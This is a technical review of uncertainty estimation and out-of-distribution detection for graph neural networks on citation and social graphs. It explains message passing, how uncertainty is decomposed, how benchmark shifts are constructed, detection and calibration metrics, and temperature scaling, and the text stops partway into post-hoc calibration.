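# Uncertainty estimation for graph neural networks under distribution shift: methods and benchmarks on citation and social graphs

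## What uncertainty means for predictions on a graph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about linked items. In a citation graph, the items, or nodes, are papers, and the links, or edges, are citations. In a social graph, the nodes are users and the edges are friendships. Each node has features, a list of numbers that describes it. In the usual task, node classification, the classes of a few nodes are known and the model predicts the classes of the others. Cora, a citation graph used in many GNN papers, contains 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and 7 subject classes, and a paper's features record which of 1,433 words it contains. On a social graph, the features might describe a user's profile and the class might be the user's community.

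A GNN makes a prediction for every node, including nodes quite unlike any in its training data. A node is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same population as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Uncertainty estimation assigns each prediction a number that should be high when the prediction is unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that links transactions to accounts, devices and payment tokens. When fraudsters change their methods, a detector could send the unfamiliar transactions to extra checks before the system approves or rejects them.

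### From neighbours to probabilities

GNNs work by message passing: in each layer, every node updates its representation (a list of numbers, at first just its features) by combining those of its neighbours. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning*, write this as two functions, one that aggregates the neighbours' representations and one that merges the result with the node's own. The best-known version is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, for which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave this rule:

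$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ is the node feature matrix. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and 1s on the diagonal to link each node to itself. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of each node's link count, including its self-link. The model learns the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

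For a single node, this is a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. The weight between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$, where $\tilde{d}$ is a node's link count. For a paper with 4 links, a neighbour with 4 links gets weight 1/4, while a neighbour with 100 links gets 1/20.

In a GCN those weights follow from the link counts alone. The graph attention network, or GAT, learns them. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, use a small neural layer to compute a score $e_{ij}$ from the representations of node $i$ and neighbour $j$, and then set

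$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,W h_j\Big)$$

with both sums running over node $i$ and its neighbours. A GAT can therefore give a closely related paper more weight than a stray citation. It learns to do so from training data, though, so nothing guarantees a sensible weight for a neighbour of a kind that training never included.

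The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest probability, here 0.67, is the usual measure of the model's confidence. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, so softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

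In the transductive setting, the test nodes are in the graph during training, but without their labels. Kipf and Welling, for example, trained on only 20 labelled papers per class but used the feature vectors of all papers, including the test papers. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent during training. Veličković and colleagues also tested this setting, training on 20 protein graphs and testing on two others. The difference between the settings affects uncertainty because an OOD paper in the transductive setting can be a neighbour of a training paper and influence what the model learns. *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the inductive setting as a common source of distribution shift, since the model learns on one graph and then runs on another.

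### When neighbours mislead

Averaging over neighbours helps if linked nodes tend to share a class, which is called homophily. Citation graphs are usually homophilous because papers mostly cite others in their own field. In heterophilous graphs, links mostly join nodes of different classes.

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, works out how edge homophily affects neighbour averaging in an idealised graph with two classes. Edge homophily $h$ is the probability that a random edge joins two nodes of the same class, and the two classes have average feature values $+r$ and $-r$. After a node of the positive class averages over its neighbours, its expected value is $(2h-1)r$. With $h = 0.9$ this is $0.8r$, which is slightly weaker than before but still on the correct side. With $h = 0.5$ it is zero, so the class signal is lost. With $h = 0.2$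 it is $-0.6r$, on the side of the wrong class, and averaging over more neighbours makes the wrong answer more consistent because it reduces the noise around this value.

A model trained on a heterophilic graph can learn to flip the sign of its neighbors' contribution. If homophily changes between training and test, the model applies a rule that no longer holds, and may do so with high confidence. Tolloso and Bacciu (2025), in *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, also conclude from tests on out-of-distribution nodes that the homophily assumption is critical to how well uncertainty estimates work.

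### Ambiguity and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a paper that applies statistics to genetics might belong in either class, and more training papers would not settle it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as with a paper on a topic that the training set barely covers, and more data should reduce it. The line between them depends on the model and the available data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, which looks purely random, but much of the uncertainty turns out to be epistemic once someone measures the force, mass and starting position.

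To separate the two, a method needs several plausible predictions for the same node, for example from several separately trained networks. The standard tool is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. With $M$ predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and their mean $\bar{p}$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

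The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the class and the choice of prediction. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, brought this split to GNNs. Here it is for two papers and two models, with the class probabilities in the order statistics / genetics and the uncertainties in bits:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
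|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Paper B | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Papers A and B have the same mean prediction and the same total uncertainty. For paper A, every model predicts 0.5 / 0.5, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. For paper B, each model assigns fairly high probability to one class, but the models differ on which class, so about half of the uncertainty is epistemic. A single network's output of 0.5 / 0.5 would not distinguish these cases.

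The formula's two parts can be poor measurements even though they always sum to the total. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the formula to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large image collection, and found that the two parts rose and fell together for every method, with rank correlations of at least 0.78. For graphs, Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, doubt that the "epistemic" scores of several popular models shrink as they should when more information is available.

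### Why a graph is harder than a pile of images

An image classifier handles each image separately, so an unusual image affects only its own prediction. A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so an unusual node can distort its neighbours' predictions. Averaging with ordinary neighbours can also make an unusual node look normal.

Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, measured both effects. When they replaced the features of a fifth of the papers in CoraML, a citation graph, with random noise, the accuracy of the ordinary models fell by more than half. The noisy papers are too few to account for the whole drop, so the models must also have misclassified many papers with intact features.

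Combining evidence from a node's neighbours can mask the fact that the node is unusual. Graph Posterior Network (GPN) can score a node's uncertainty from its own features alone or after combining evidence from the neighbourhood. The two scores can be compared by AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) node gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution node, which is 50% for guessing. When the OOD nodes were papers with random 0-or-1 features, AUROC was 89% from own features and only 55% with the neighbourhood. When they were papers from classes left out of training, it was 81% from own features and 86% with the neighbourhood. Papers from a left-out class tend to cite each other, so their neighbours are also unfamiliar to the model, whereas a single paper with random features has normal neighbours.

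Stadler and colleagues propose three axioms for a node's uncertainty. A node without neighbours should become more uncertain as its features move away from the training features. A node should become epistemically more certain if its neighbours are more certain. It should have higher aleatoric uncertainty if its neighbours' predictions are ambiguous or conflict with one another. These axioms are reasonable for a homophilic graph. Stadler and colleagues state that the axioms do not cover heterophilic graphs, where two linked nodes may have good reason to differ in uncertainty.

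### What can shift

"Different from the training data" covers several changes. On a citation graph:

- The features shift when authors adopt new vocabulary for the same subjects.
- The links shift when papers start to cite more widely, or when the graph grows and older papers gather citations.
- New classes appear when a field emerges that had no label in training.
- The relation between inputs and labels changes when, say, a library starts to file the same kind of paper under a different subject.

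*A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs (features, structure or graph size) and concept shift as a change in how inputs relate to labels. It treats new classes as a special case of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

Papers differ in what they classify as covariate shift and concept shift. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) classifies a change in homophily as concept shift because the change alters how links depend on labels. *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024) defines structure shift as a change in how links and labels occur together, and classifies it as covariate shift, assuming that the graph still determines the labels in the same way.

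The kind of shift limits what an uncertainty score can achieve. If a paper belongs to a new class, any label the model gives it is wrong, so a warning is always useful. A paper with unfamiliar vocabulary may still get the correct label. If only the relation between inputs and labels changes, the inputs look the same as in training, so no score that depends on the inputs alone can flag the problem. Whether data counts as in-distribution or out-of-distribution also depends on the purpose. Cai and colleagues consider a graph of known classes from a new source, which a detector of new classes should accept and a detector of new sources should reject.

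### Three demands on one number

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines three properties people want from an uncertainty score. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection requires the score to separate OOD inputs from in-distribution (ID) ones. Error detection, which the paper calls failure prediction, concerns only ID inputs and requires lower confidence on wrong predictions than on right ones.

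If a model classifies 80 out of 100 in-distribution papers correctly and gives all 100 a confidence of 0.8, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 20 errors. If it instead gives 0.99 to each correct prediction and 0.95 to each wrong one, a threshold of 0.97 catches every error, but its average confidence is 0.98 while its accuracy is 80%. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) shows the same difference between calibration and error detection with two simulated models. One model's confidences are a shifted copy of the other's, so both detect errors equally well, regardless of calibration.

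This happens with real methods too. In Mucsányi and colleagues' image tests, the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training classes, was the best at spotting corrupted images but could not separate right from wrong predictions on clean ones. They had tuned it on the same level of corruption, and its advantage vanished one level up. Zhu and colleagues, also working with images, found that many popular calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods make error detection worse. The calibration methods often just lower confidence to match average accuracy, and the OOD methods lower the confidence of correct in-distribution predictions, so both bring the confidence of right and wrong predictions closer together.

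The noisy CoraML papers are OOD by construction, so an OOD detector should flag them. But GPN still classified 81% of the papers with random 0-or-1 features correctly by using information from their neighbours, so an error detector should not flag most of them. A single score therefore cannot serve both purposes. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found on six graphs that a measure of conflicting evidence was best for finding errors, while a measure of missing evidence was best for finding OOD nodes.

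How well a method detects out-of-distribution (OOD) nodes can also depend on the kind of shift. Stadler and colleagues tested a GCN with the energy score, the negative log of the summed exponentials of the logits, which should be higher for nodes that are more likely to be OOD. On CoraML, its AUROC was 83% for left-out classes but 0.3% for papers with Gaussian noise as features. An AUROC that far below the 50% expected from guessing means the score rated nearly every noisy paper as more familiar than the normal ones. This probably happened because the noise was far outside the range of word features and inflated the logits, and large logits give a low energy.

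## The test graphs, the ways of creating shift, and the metrics

On CoraML, the energy score did well on left-out classes but far worse than chance on noisy nodes. The graph and type of model were the same, so the difference came from how Stadler and colleagues created the OOD nodes. Results also depend on the graph and on what a metric counts, and studies differ in both.

### The graphs

Most tests of uncertainty for single nodes use a small set of public graphs. The sizes below for CoraML, CiteSeer, PubMed and the Coauthor and Amazon graphs come from *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023). Those for Cora and Twitch come from *Energy-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and those for ogbn-arxiv and Reddit from *Text Meets Topology*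 (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025).

| Graph | Node | Link | Nodes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | paper | citation | 2,708 | 7 |
| CoraML | paper | citation | 2,995 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | paper | citation | 3,327 | 6 |
| PubMed | medical paper | citation | 19,717 | 3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | computer science paper | citation | 169,343 | 40 |
| Coauthor-CS | researcher | joint paper | 18,333 | 15 |
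| Coauthor-Physics | researcher | joint paper | 34,493 | 5 |
| Amazon-Photo | product | customers often buy both | 7,484 | 8 |
| Amazon-Computers | product | customers often buy both | 13,381 | 10 |
| Twitch | user of the streaming site | users follow each other | 1,912 to 9,498 per region | 2 |
| Reddit | forum user | reply | 33,434 | 2 |

Datasets with the same name can differ slightly between papers. Amazon-Photo has 7,484 products in Bazhenov and colleagues' paper and 7,650 in Wu and colleagues'. Edge counts vary more. Wu and colleagues report 5,429 links in Cora, while Wang and colleagues report 10,556, probably because they count each link once in each direction.

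Cora uses word features, while ogbn-arxiv summarises each paper's title and abstract in 128 numbers. On Twitch, the features describe the games a user plays, and the label is whether the user streams mature content. On Reddit, the features come from the text of a user's last three posts, and the label is whether the user is popular.

Only Twitch and Reddit are social networks in the usual sense. The Coauthor graphs also link people, but through joint papers. *G-OSR* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for recognising unseen classes, lists them under citation networks, although their links are not citations. The evidence on social graphs is therefore thin, and both classification tasks are hard. With only two classes, a GCN classified about 70% of in-distribution users correctly on Twitch in Wu and colleagues' tests, and 62% on Reddit in Wang and colleagues' tests.

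### Leaving classes out

Researchers imitate the arrival of a new field by withholding the labels of some classes during training and counting nodes from those classes as OOD at test time. Dong and colleagues train on 4 of the 7 classes in Cora, 8 of 15 in Coauthor-CS, and 20 of 40 in ogbn-arxiv.

Studies differ on whether the withheld nodes stay in the graph during training. Stadler and colleagues keep them without labels, so a training node can still receive messages from an OOD neighbour. Wang and colleagues remove them. In one of their Cora splits, the model trains on 1,412 papers with 5,314 links, then runs on the full graph of 10,556 links and scores the other 1,296 papers.

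The choice of withheld classes also matters. Wang and colleagues choose them at random, to resemble the training classes, or to differ from them as much as possible. For the last two, a language model picks the classes from their names and descriptions. A withheld class on learning theory should be harder to detect among machine learning papers than one on music. On Cora, the three choices also produce OOD groups of different sizes, from 941 to 1,587 papers, or 35% to 59% of the graph.

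A withheld class is an imperfect stand-in for a new field. Its hundreds of papers come from the same years and database as the training papers, and they mostly cite each other. A newly emerged field would have few papers, and these would mostly cite older fields. Methods that combine evidence from neighbours therefore have an advantage in this test that they might lose in practice.

The test that withholds classes also needs a graph with enough of them. Wang and colleagues skip it on Reddit, which has two classes, and PubMed, which has three. Twitch also has two, and withholding one would leave nothing to classify, so neither social graph allows this test.

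### Replacing features with noise

Stadler and colleagues pick nodes at random and replace the features of one node at a time with noise, keeping the other nodes' features fixed. They compare the model's uncertainty for the node before and after the change. Bernoulli noise sets each feature to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Gaussian noise draws each feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

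Bernoulli noise has been described as a small perturbation because 0 and 1 are legitimate values for a word feature. But the word counts it produces are extreme. CoraML has 2,879 word features, so a noisy paper contains about 1,440 different words, far more than a normal abstract.

Gaussian noise is a milder shift on ogbn-arxiv than on CoraML, because ogbn-arxiv's features are already real numbers. An ensemble of ordinary GCNs (several networks trained separately, with averaged predictions) correctly classified 21% of the papers with Gaussian noise in their features on CoraML and 49% on ogbn-arxiv, even though ogbn-arxiv has 40 classes and CoraML has 7.

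Stadler and colleagues add Gaussian noise to a growing share of the nodes, up to 80% and more, and track accuracy, calibration and average uncertainty. This shows how a large number of unusual nodes affects the rest of the graph, which perturbing one node at a time does not. They also randomly change a growing share of the links, which raised the aleatoric uncertainty of every model they tested.

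Noise does not change a paper's subject or citations, so a high AUROC on this test is evidence that a method can detect corrupted records, but only weak evidence that it would detect a new topic.

### A random graph, mixed features, regions and years

Wu and colleagues tested GNNSafe, their energy-based detector, on a wider set of shifts. They used left-out classes and two synthetic shifts on Cora, Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS, because these graphs have no natural division into familiar and unfamiliar parts.

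A stochastic block model creates the structure shift by generating a random graph. The model puts nodes into groups and links each pair with a probability that depends only on their groups. Nodes from the original graph are in-distribution (ID), and nodes from the random graph are out-of-distribution (OOD).

For the feature shift, they keep the original links and create new features by random interpolation between nodes. Wang and colleagues later used a version with an explicit formula:

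$$\tilde{x}_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\big(w\,x_j + (1-w)\,x_k\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's own feature vector, $x_j$ and $x_k$ belong to two randomly chosen nodes, $w$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. For word features, with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $w = 0.5$, the formula would give the value 0.35 to a word that occurs only in paper $j$. No real paper has such a value, because each word is marked 1 if present and 0 if absent.

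The other two shifts use real differences:

- **Twitch.** The model trains on the network of German-language users. The OOD nodes are users in the Spanish, French and Russian networks, which have no links to the German one.
- **ogbn-arxiv.** Papers from before 2015 are ID and papers from after 2017 are OOD. For a second version of the detector that learns from outlier examples, Wu and colleagues use the papers from 2015 and 2016.

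These tests vary in difficulty. The simplest baseline treats low softmax confidence as a sign that a node is OOD. Its AUROC was 98% for the random graph on Amazon-Photo, 91% for left-out classes on Cora, 64% on ogbn-arxiv and 34% on Twitch. On Twitch it was below 50% in each of the three test regions, so the model was usually more confident about users from other regions than about users from the region it was trained on. Wu and colleagues suggest that the real shifts may be smaller than the synthetic ones and therefore harder to detect. A method can score well on average because of the synthetic tests and still fail on Twitch, the only social graph in the set.

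On ogbn-arxiv, the baseline's AUROC rose from 62% for 2018 papers to 67% for 2020 papers, as one would expect if papers drift gradually. Publication year is only a rough guide to unfamiliarity, though. A 2018 paper that continues an old line of work counts as OOD even if it has the usual vocabulary and citations. It also belongs to one of the same 40 subjects, so the model may classify it correctly. Wu and colleagues report accuracy for ID nodes only, so their results do not show how often flagging a node as OOD would have prevented a mistake.

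### Splitting a graph by its structure

A split by year also changes the structure, because older papers have had more time to gather citations. Bazhenov and colleagues create similar shifts on graphs without dates:

1. They compute one structural number for every node.
2. They sort the nodes by this number and assign half of them to the ID group.
3. They divide the ID half at random, using 30% of all nodes for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.
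4. From the other half, they set aside the 10% nearest the boundary for optional validation and test on the most extreme 40%.

They use three structural numbers. The first is PageRank, which measures a node's importance by imagining a walker who follows random links and sometimes jumps elsewhere:

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,A D^{-1}\pi + \alpha\,p$$

$A$ is the adjacency matrix, $D$ contains the link counts, $\alpha$ is the probability of a jump, and $p$ gives the probability of landing on each node after a jump. The solution $\pi$ is the long-run share of time the walker spends at each node.

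The popularity split uses this number with equal jump probabilities and treats the least important nodes as OOD. It imitates a project that labels the most cited papers or the most influential users first. In the locality split, every jump returns to the most important node, so nodes far from it get low values and become OOD. This resembles how a crawler discovers a social network's users by following the friends of users it already knows.

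The density split uses the local clustering coefficient,

$$c_i = \frac{2\gamma_i}{d_i(d_i-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the number of links among them. A paper with four neighbours and three links among them has $c_i = 6/12 = 0.5$. Nodes with low values are OOD.

Bazhenov and colleagues trained an ordinary GCN, measured how much its accuracy fell from ID to OOD test nodes, and used the entropy of its softmax probabilities as an OOD score. The table gives averages over seven graphs from the list above (all except Cora, ogbn-arxiv, Twitch and Reddit) and OGB-Products, a co-purchase graph with 2.4 million products. The columns show the base setup, with half the nodes in the OOD part, and two setups with smaller OOD parts.

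| Split | 50% OOD: accuracy drop | 50% OOD: AUROC | 30% OOD: accuracy drop | 30% OOD: AUROC | 10% OOD: accuracy drop | 10% OOD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 4.4% | 81% | 3.3% | 81% | 6.4% | 79% |
| Locality | 13.6% | 86% | 4.7% | 79% | 1.0% | 73% |
| Density | 5.5% | 52% | 6.2% | 54% | 10.6% | 63% |

The drops are relative to the starting accuracy. On CoraML with the locality split, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 72.1%, a loss of 12.3 percentage points that is reported as a 14.6% drop.

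In the base setup, the locality split reduces accuracy the most, with a drop of 31% on Amazon-Photo. The drop almost disappears when only a tenth of the nodes are OOD, because the training nodes then come from nearly every region of the graph. How the three shifts rank in difficulty therefore depends on the share of nodes treated as OOD. The locality split also changes the mix of classes more than the other two, so part of its effect may come from rare or missing classes rather than distance.

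The density split was the hardest for OOD detection. In the base setup, AUROC was below 50% on four of the eight graphs: 44% on Amazon-Computers, 41% on Amazon-Photo, 38% on Coauthor-Physics and 36% on OGB-Products. Bazhenov and colleagues attribute the poor results to a known limit of standard GNNs, which cannot count triangles (three nodes that all link to each other) and so cannot detect a change in density. That would explain an AUROC near 50%, but not values as low as 36%, which mean that the model was usually more certain about the OOD nodes than about the in-distribution ones.

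One likely reason is that the low-density half contains many of the hubs, the nodes with the most links. A prediction for a hub combines information from many neighbours, which tends to make it confident. That confidence may also be justified. On OGB-Products, accuracy fell by only 0.12% on the OOD nodes, so flagging them all would have produced many needless warnings. On CoraML, accuracy fell by 17% and the AUROC was 82%.

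Bazhenov and colleagues also changed the GCN to give each node's own features more influence relative to its neighbours'. Accuracy on OOD nodes usually improved, but OOD detection got worse on nearly every graph under the popularity and locality splits. They interpret this as a trade-off in which representations that change little under a shift help classification but make the shift harder to detect. The more elaborate uncertainty methods did not solve the problem either. Softmax entropy was the best of six methods on the popularity split, and ensembles of GCNs were best on the locality and density splits.

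All eight graphs are homophilous, and none is a social network, although the locality split is partly motivated by social network crawling. The shifts are also synthetic, as Bazhenov and colleagues acknowledge.

### Covariate and concept shift in the GOOD benchmark

The Graph OOD Benchmark, or GOOD, which Gui and colleagues published in 2022, separates covariate shift from concept shift, which the structural splits mix.

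According to Bazhenov and colleagues, GOOD's node-level shifts mostly use a property of the nodes, such as a paper's word count or publication year, or the language of users in a social network. On some citation graphs, they use the number of links. A covariate shift by word count could involve training on short papers and testing on long ones. For a concept shift, the training set could be chosen so that long papers mostly belong to one subject, with that pattern changed in the test set. A model that learned to predict subject from length would then make mistakes.

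Creating a pure version of either shift requires knowing which features determine the label and which are only associated with it. Bazhenov and colleagues argue that this is possible only on synthetic graphs or by adding artificial features to real ones, and that the two shifts usually occur together in practice. Separating them still helps with diagnosis, because only covariate shift can be detected from the inputs.

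### Edited texts and rewired links

Wang and colleagues built TextTopoOOD for graphs whose nodes have text, such as abstracts, product reviews or forum posts. It covers 11 graphs and includes left-out classes, mixed features and the ogbn-arxiv split by year, as well as four further shifts:

- **Text edits.** They replace words with synonyms or antonyms and add typing errors.
- **Rewiring.** They replace some or all links with links from a stochastic block model.
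- **Links by similarity.** They rebuild the graph by linking nodes whose texts have a chosen degree of similarity, with the same number of links as before.
- **Text swaps.** They exchange texts between nodes of the same class, of different classes, or at random.

The text edits are meant to imitate changes in vocabulary, for example when marketing copy replaces "eco-friendly" with "sustainable". In the experiments, Wang and colleagues replace every word that has a substitute in their dictionary and put an error into each replacement, so the result looks more like damaged text than a change in style.

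On a homophilous citation graph, rewiring mainly reduces homophily. The block model sets the probability of a link between two nodes to the density of the original graph times a factor that depends on whether the nodes are in the same class. The "mild" setting replaces a fifth of the links and uses a factor of 0.7 for pairs in the same class and 0.5 for pairs in different classes. With seven classes of equal size, about six out of seven possible pairs are in different classes, so only about 19% of the new links would join nodes of the same class. The "strong" setting replaces all the links and uses factors of 0.4 and 0.7, which lowers this share to about 9%.

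Swapping texts between nodes of the same class leaves every text genuine and every class label correct, so the shift is visible only when a node's text is compared with its neighbours. A detector that uses only the node's own features cannot find it.

Stronger shifts were easier to detect. On CiteSeer, AUROC was 72% with mild rewiring and 95% with strong rewiring. Combining mild rewiring with the weakest feature mixing gave 94%, compared with 84% for the mixing alone. On ogbn-arxiv, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 68% across shifts, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so the average is a poor estimate of its performance on any particular shift.

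### AUROC and AUPR

AUROC is the share of all pairs of one OOD node and one ID node in which the OOD node has the higher uncertainty. Suppose two OOD nodes have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.6, and two ID nodes have 0.7 and 0.2. The OOD node has the higher value in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 75%. Swapping which group is called positive doesn't change AUROC, as long as the score is reversed too. Bazhenov and colleagues treat OOD nodes as positive and Wu and colleagues treat ID nodes as positive, but their AUROC values have the same meaning.

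AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of nodes assigned to the positive class that belong to it, and recall is the share of positive nodes that the method finds. Each score threshold gives one pair of values, and together these pairs form the curve. Random scores give an AUPR about equal to the share of positive nodes in the test set, so this baseline depends on the test set.

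Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of positive nodes in the test set. On Cora with the random-graph shift, Wu and colleagues report an AUROC of 50% and an AUPR of 27% for the detector ODIN. The standard Cora split has 1,000 test papers, which count as positive, and the random graph adds 2,708 OOD nodes, so guessing would also give an AUPR of 27%. In Bazhenov and colleagues' base setup, the test set has four OOD nodes for every ID node, so guessing would give 80% with OOD as the positive class.

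Conventions can differ even within one table. In Dong and colleagues' results on Cora, ODIN and the anomaly detector AnomalyDAE have nearly the same AUROC, 47% and 48%, but AUPRs of 21% and 65%. Because both methods perform near chance, the gap in AUPR suggests that their scores were computed with different positive classes or on different test nodes.

### The two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which group is positive:

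- With ID as positive, as in Wu and colleagues' paper, the threshold accepts 95% of ID nodes. FPR95 is the share of OOD nodes that the detector misses.
- With OOD as positive, as in Dong and colleagues' description, the threshold catches 95% of OOD nodes. FPR95 is the share of ID nodes that the detector flags by mistake.

The two conventions can give very different FPR95 values for the same scores. Suppose that 90 of 100 OOD nodes have higher uncertainty than any ID node, while the scores of the other 10 are distributed like those of ID nodes. AUROC is then 95%. Under the first convention, the threshold flags 5% of ID nodes and misses about 9.5 of the 100 OOD nodes, so FPR95 is 9.5%. Under the second, the threshold must catch 95 OOD nodes, including half of the 10 that score like ID nodes. It therefore also flags half of the ID nodes, and FPR95 is 50%.

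A paper's FPR95 values may not follow the definition it gives. For left-out classes on Cora, Dong and colleagues report an FPR95 of 88.95% for GKDE, a method that estimates evidence for each class. Wu and colleagues report the same FPR95, AUROC, AUPR and accuracy, to the last digit. The two papers define FPR95 in opposite ways, so at least one of them probably reports a value that does not match its own definition.

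### When OOD nodes are rare

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD nodes are, but the share of flagged nodes that are actually OOD does. If a detector flags 5% of ID nodes and 40% of OOD nodes, then among 1,000 nodes of which 100 are OOD, it flags about 45 ID nodes and 40 OOD nodes, so about 47% of its warnings are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 nodes are OOD, it flags about 50 ID nodes and 4 OOD nodes, and about 7% of its warnings are correct.

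| | 10% of nodes are OOD | 50% of nodes are OOD |
|---|---|---|
| OOD nodes | 100 | 500 |
| OOD nodes flagged | 40 | 200 |
| ID nodes flagged | 45 | 25 |
| Precision | 40 / 85 = 47% | 200 / 225 = 89% |

Under Wu and colleagues' convention, FPR95 is 60% in both cases, because the detector misses 60% of OOD nodes when it accepts 95% of ID nodes. If only 1% of nodes were OOD, precision would fall to about 7%, so more than nine in ten warnings would be false. Many benchmarks have roughly as many OOD nodes as ID nodes, or more, but a library or social network may see only a few unfamiliar items at a time.

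These metrics also don't determine which threshold to use. Cai and colleagues list threshold selection, the definition of OOD, and access to the test graph among the reasons performance can differ between studies.

### ECE, NLL and Brier score

Calibration metrics compare the model's probabilities with what actually happened. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

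$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose 60 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 48 are correct, while 40 have confidence 0.6 and 26 are correct. The accuracies are 0.80 and 0.65, so ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

Calibration errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a model gives 100 nodes a confidence of 0.8. It correctly classifies all 50 nodes whose neighbours share their class, but only 30 of the 50 with mixed neighbours. The bin's accuracy is 0.8, so ECE is zero, even though the model is underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second. ECE can therefore hide serious miscalibration on graphs, where accuracy often depends on a node's neighbours.

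The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigned to the true class. A probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

The Brier score is the average of $\sum_c (p_c - y_c)^2$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.14 if the first class is correct and 1.34 if the third is. The score never exceeds 2, so a single bad prediction affects it less than NLL.

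On average, NLL and the Brier score are both lowest when the stated probabilities match the true ones, but they also reward accuracy. With two classes, a model that is right half the time at a confidence of 0.5 and one that is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.9 both have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.50 and 0.18. A change to a model can therefore lower its NLL or Brier score by improving its predictions, its calibration or both.

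NLL is undefined for nodes from left-out classes because the model assigns no probability to their true class. ECE can still be computed, but it equals the model's average confidence because every prediction is wrong.

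## Correcting confidence after training, and what shift does to it

Post-hoc calibration can improve a trained network's calibration without retraining it. It learns a small adjustment to the logits, usually from the labelled validation nodes. The adjustment works well on test nodes from the same distribution, but it may be wrong after a shift, and there are often no new labels to correct it with.

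### One temperature for all nodes

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z / T)$$

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.67 at $T = 1$, rises to 0.87 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.51 at $T = 2$. An over-confident model therefore needs a temperature above 1, and an under-confident one needs a temperature below 1. The usual procedure is to pick the $T$ that minimises NLL on the validation nodes.

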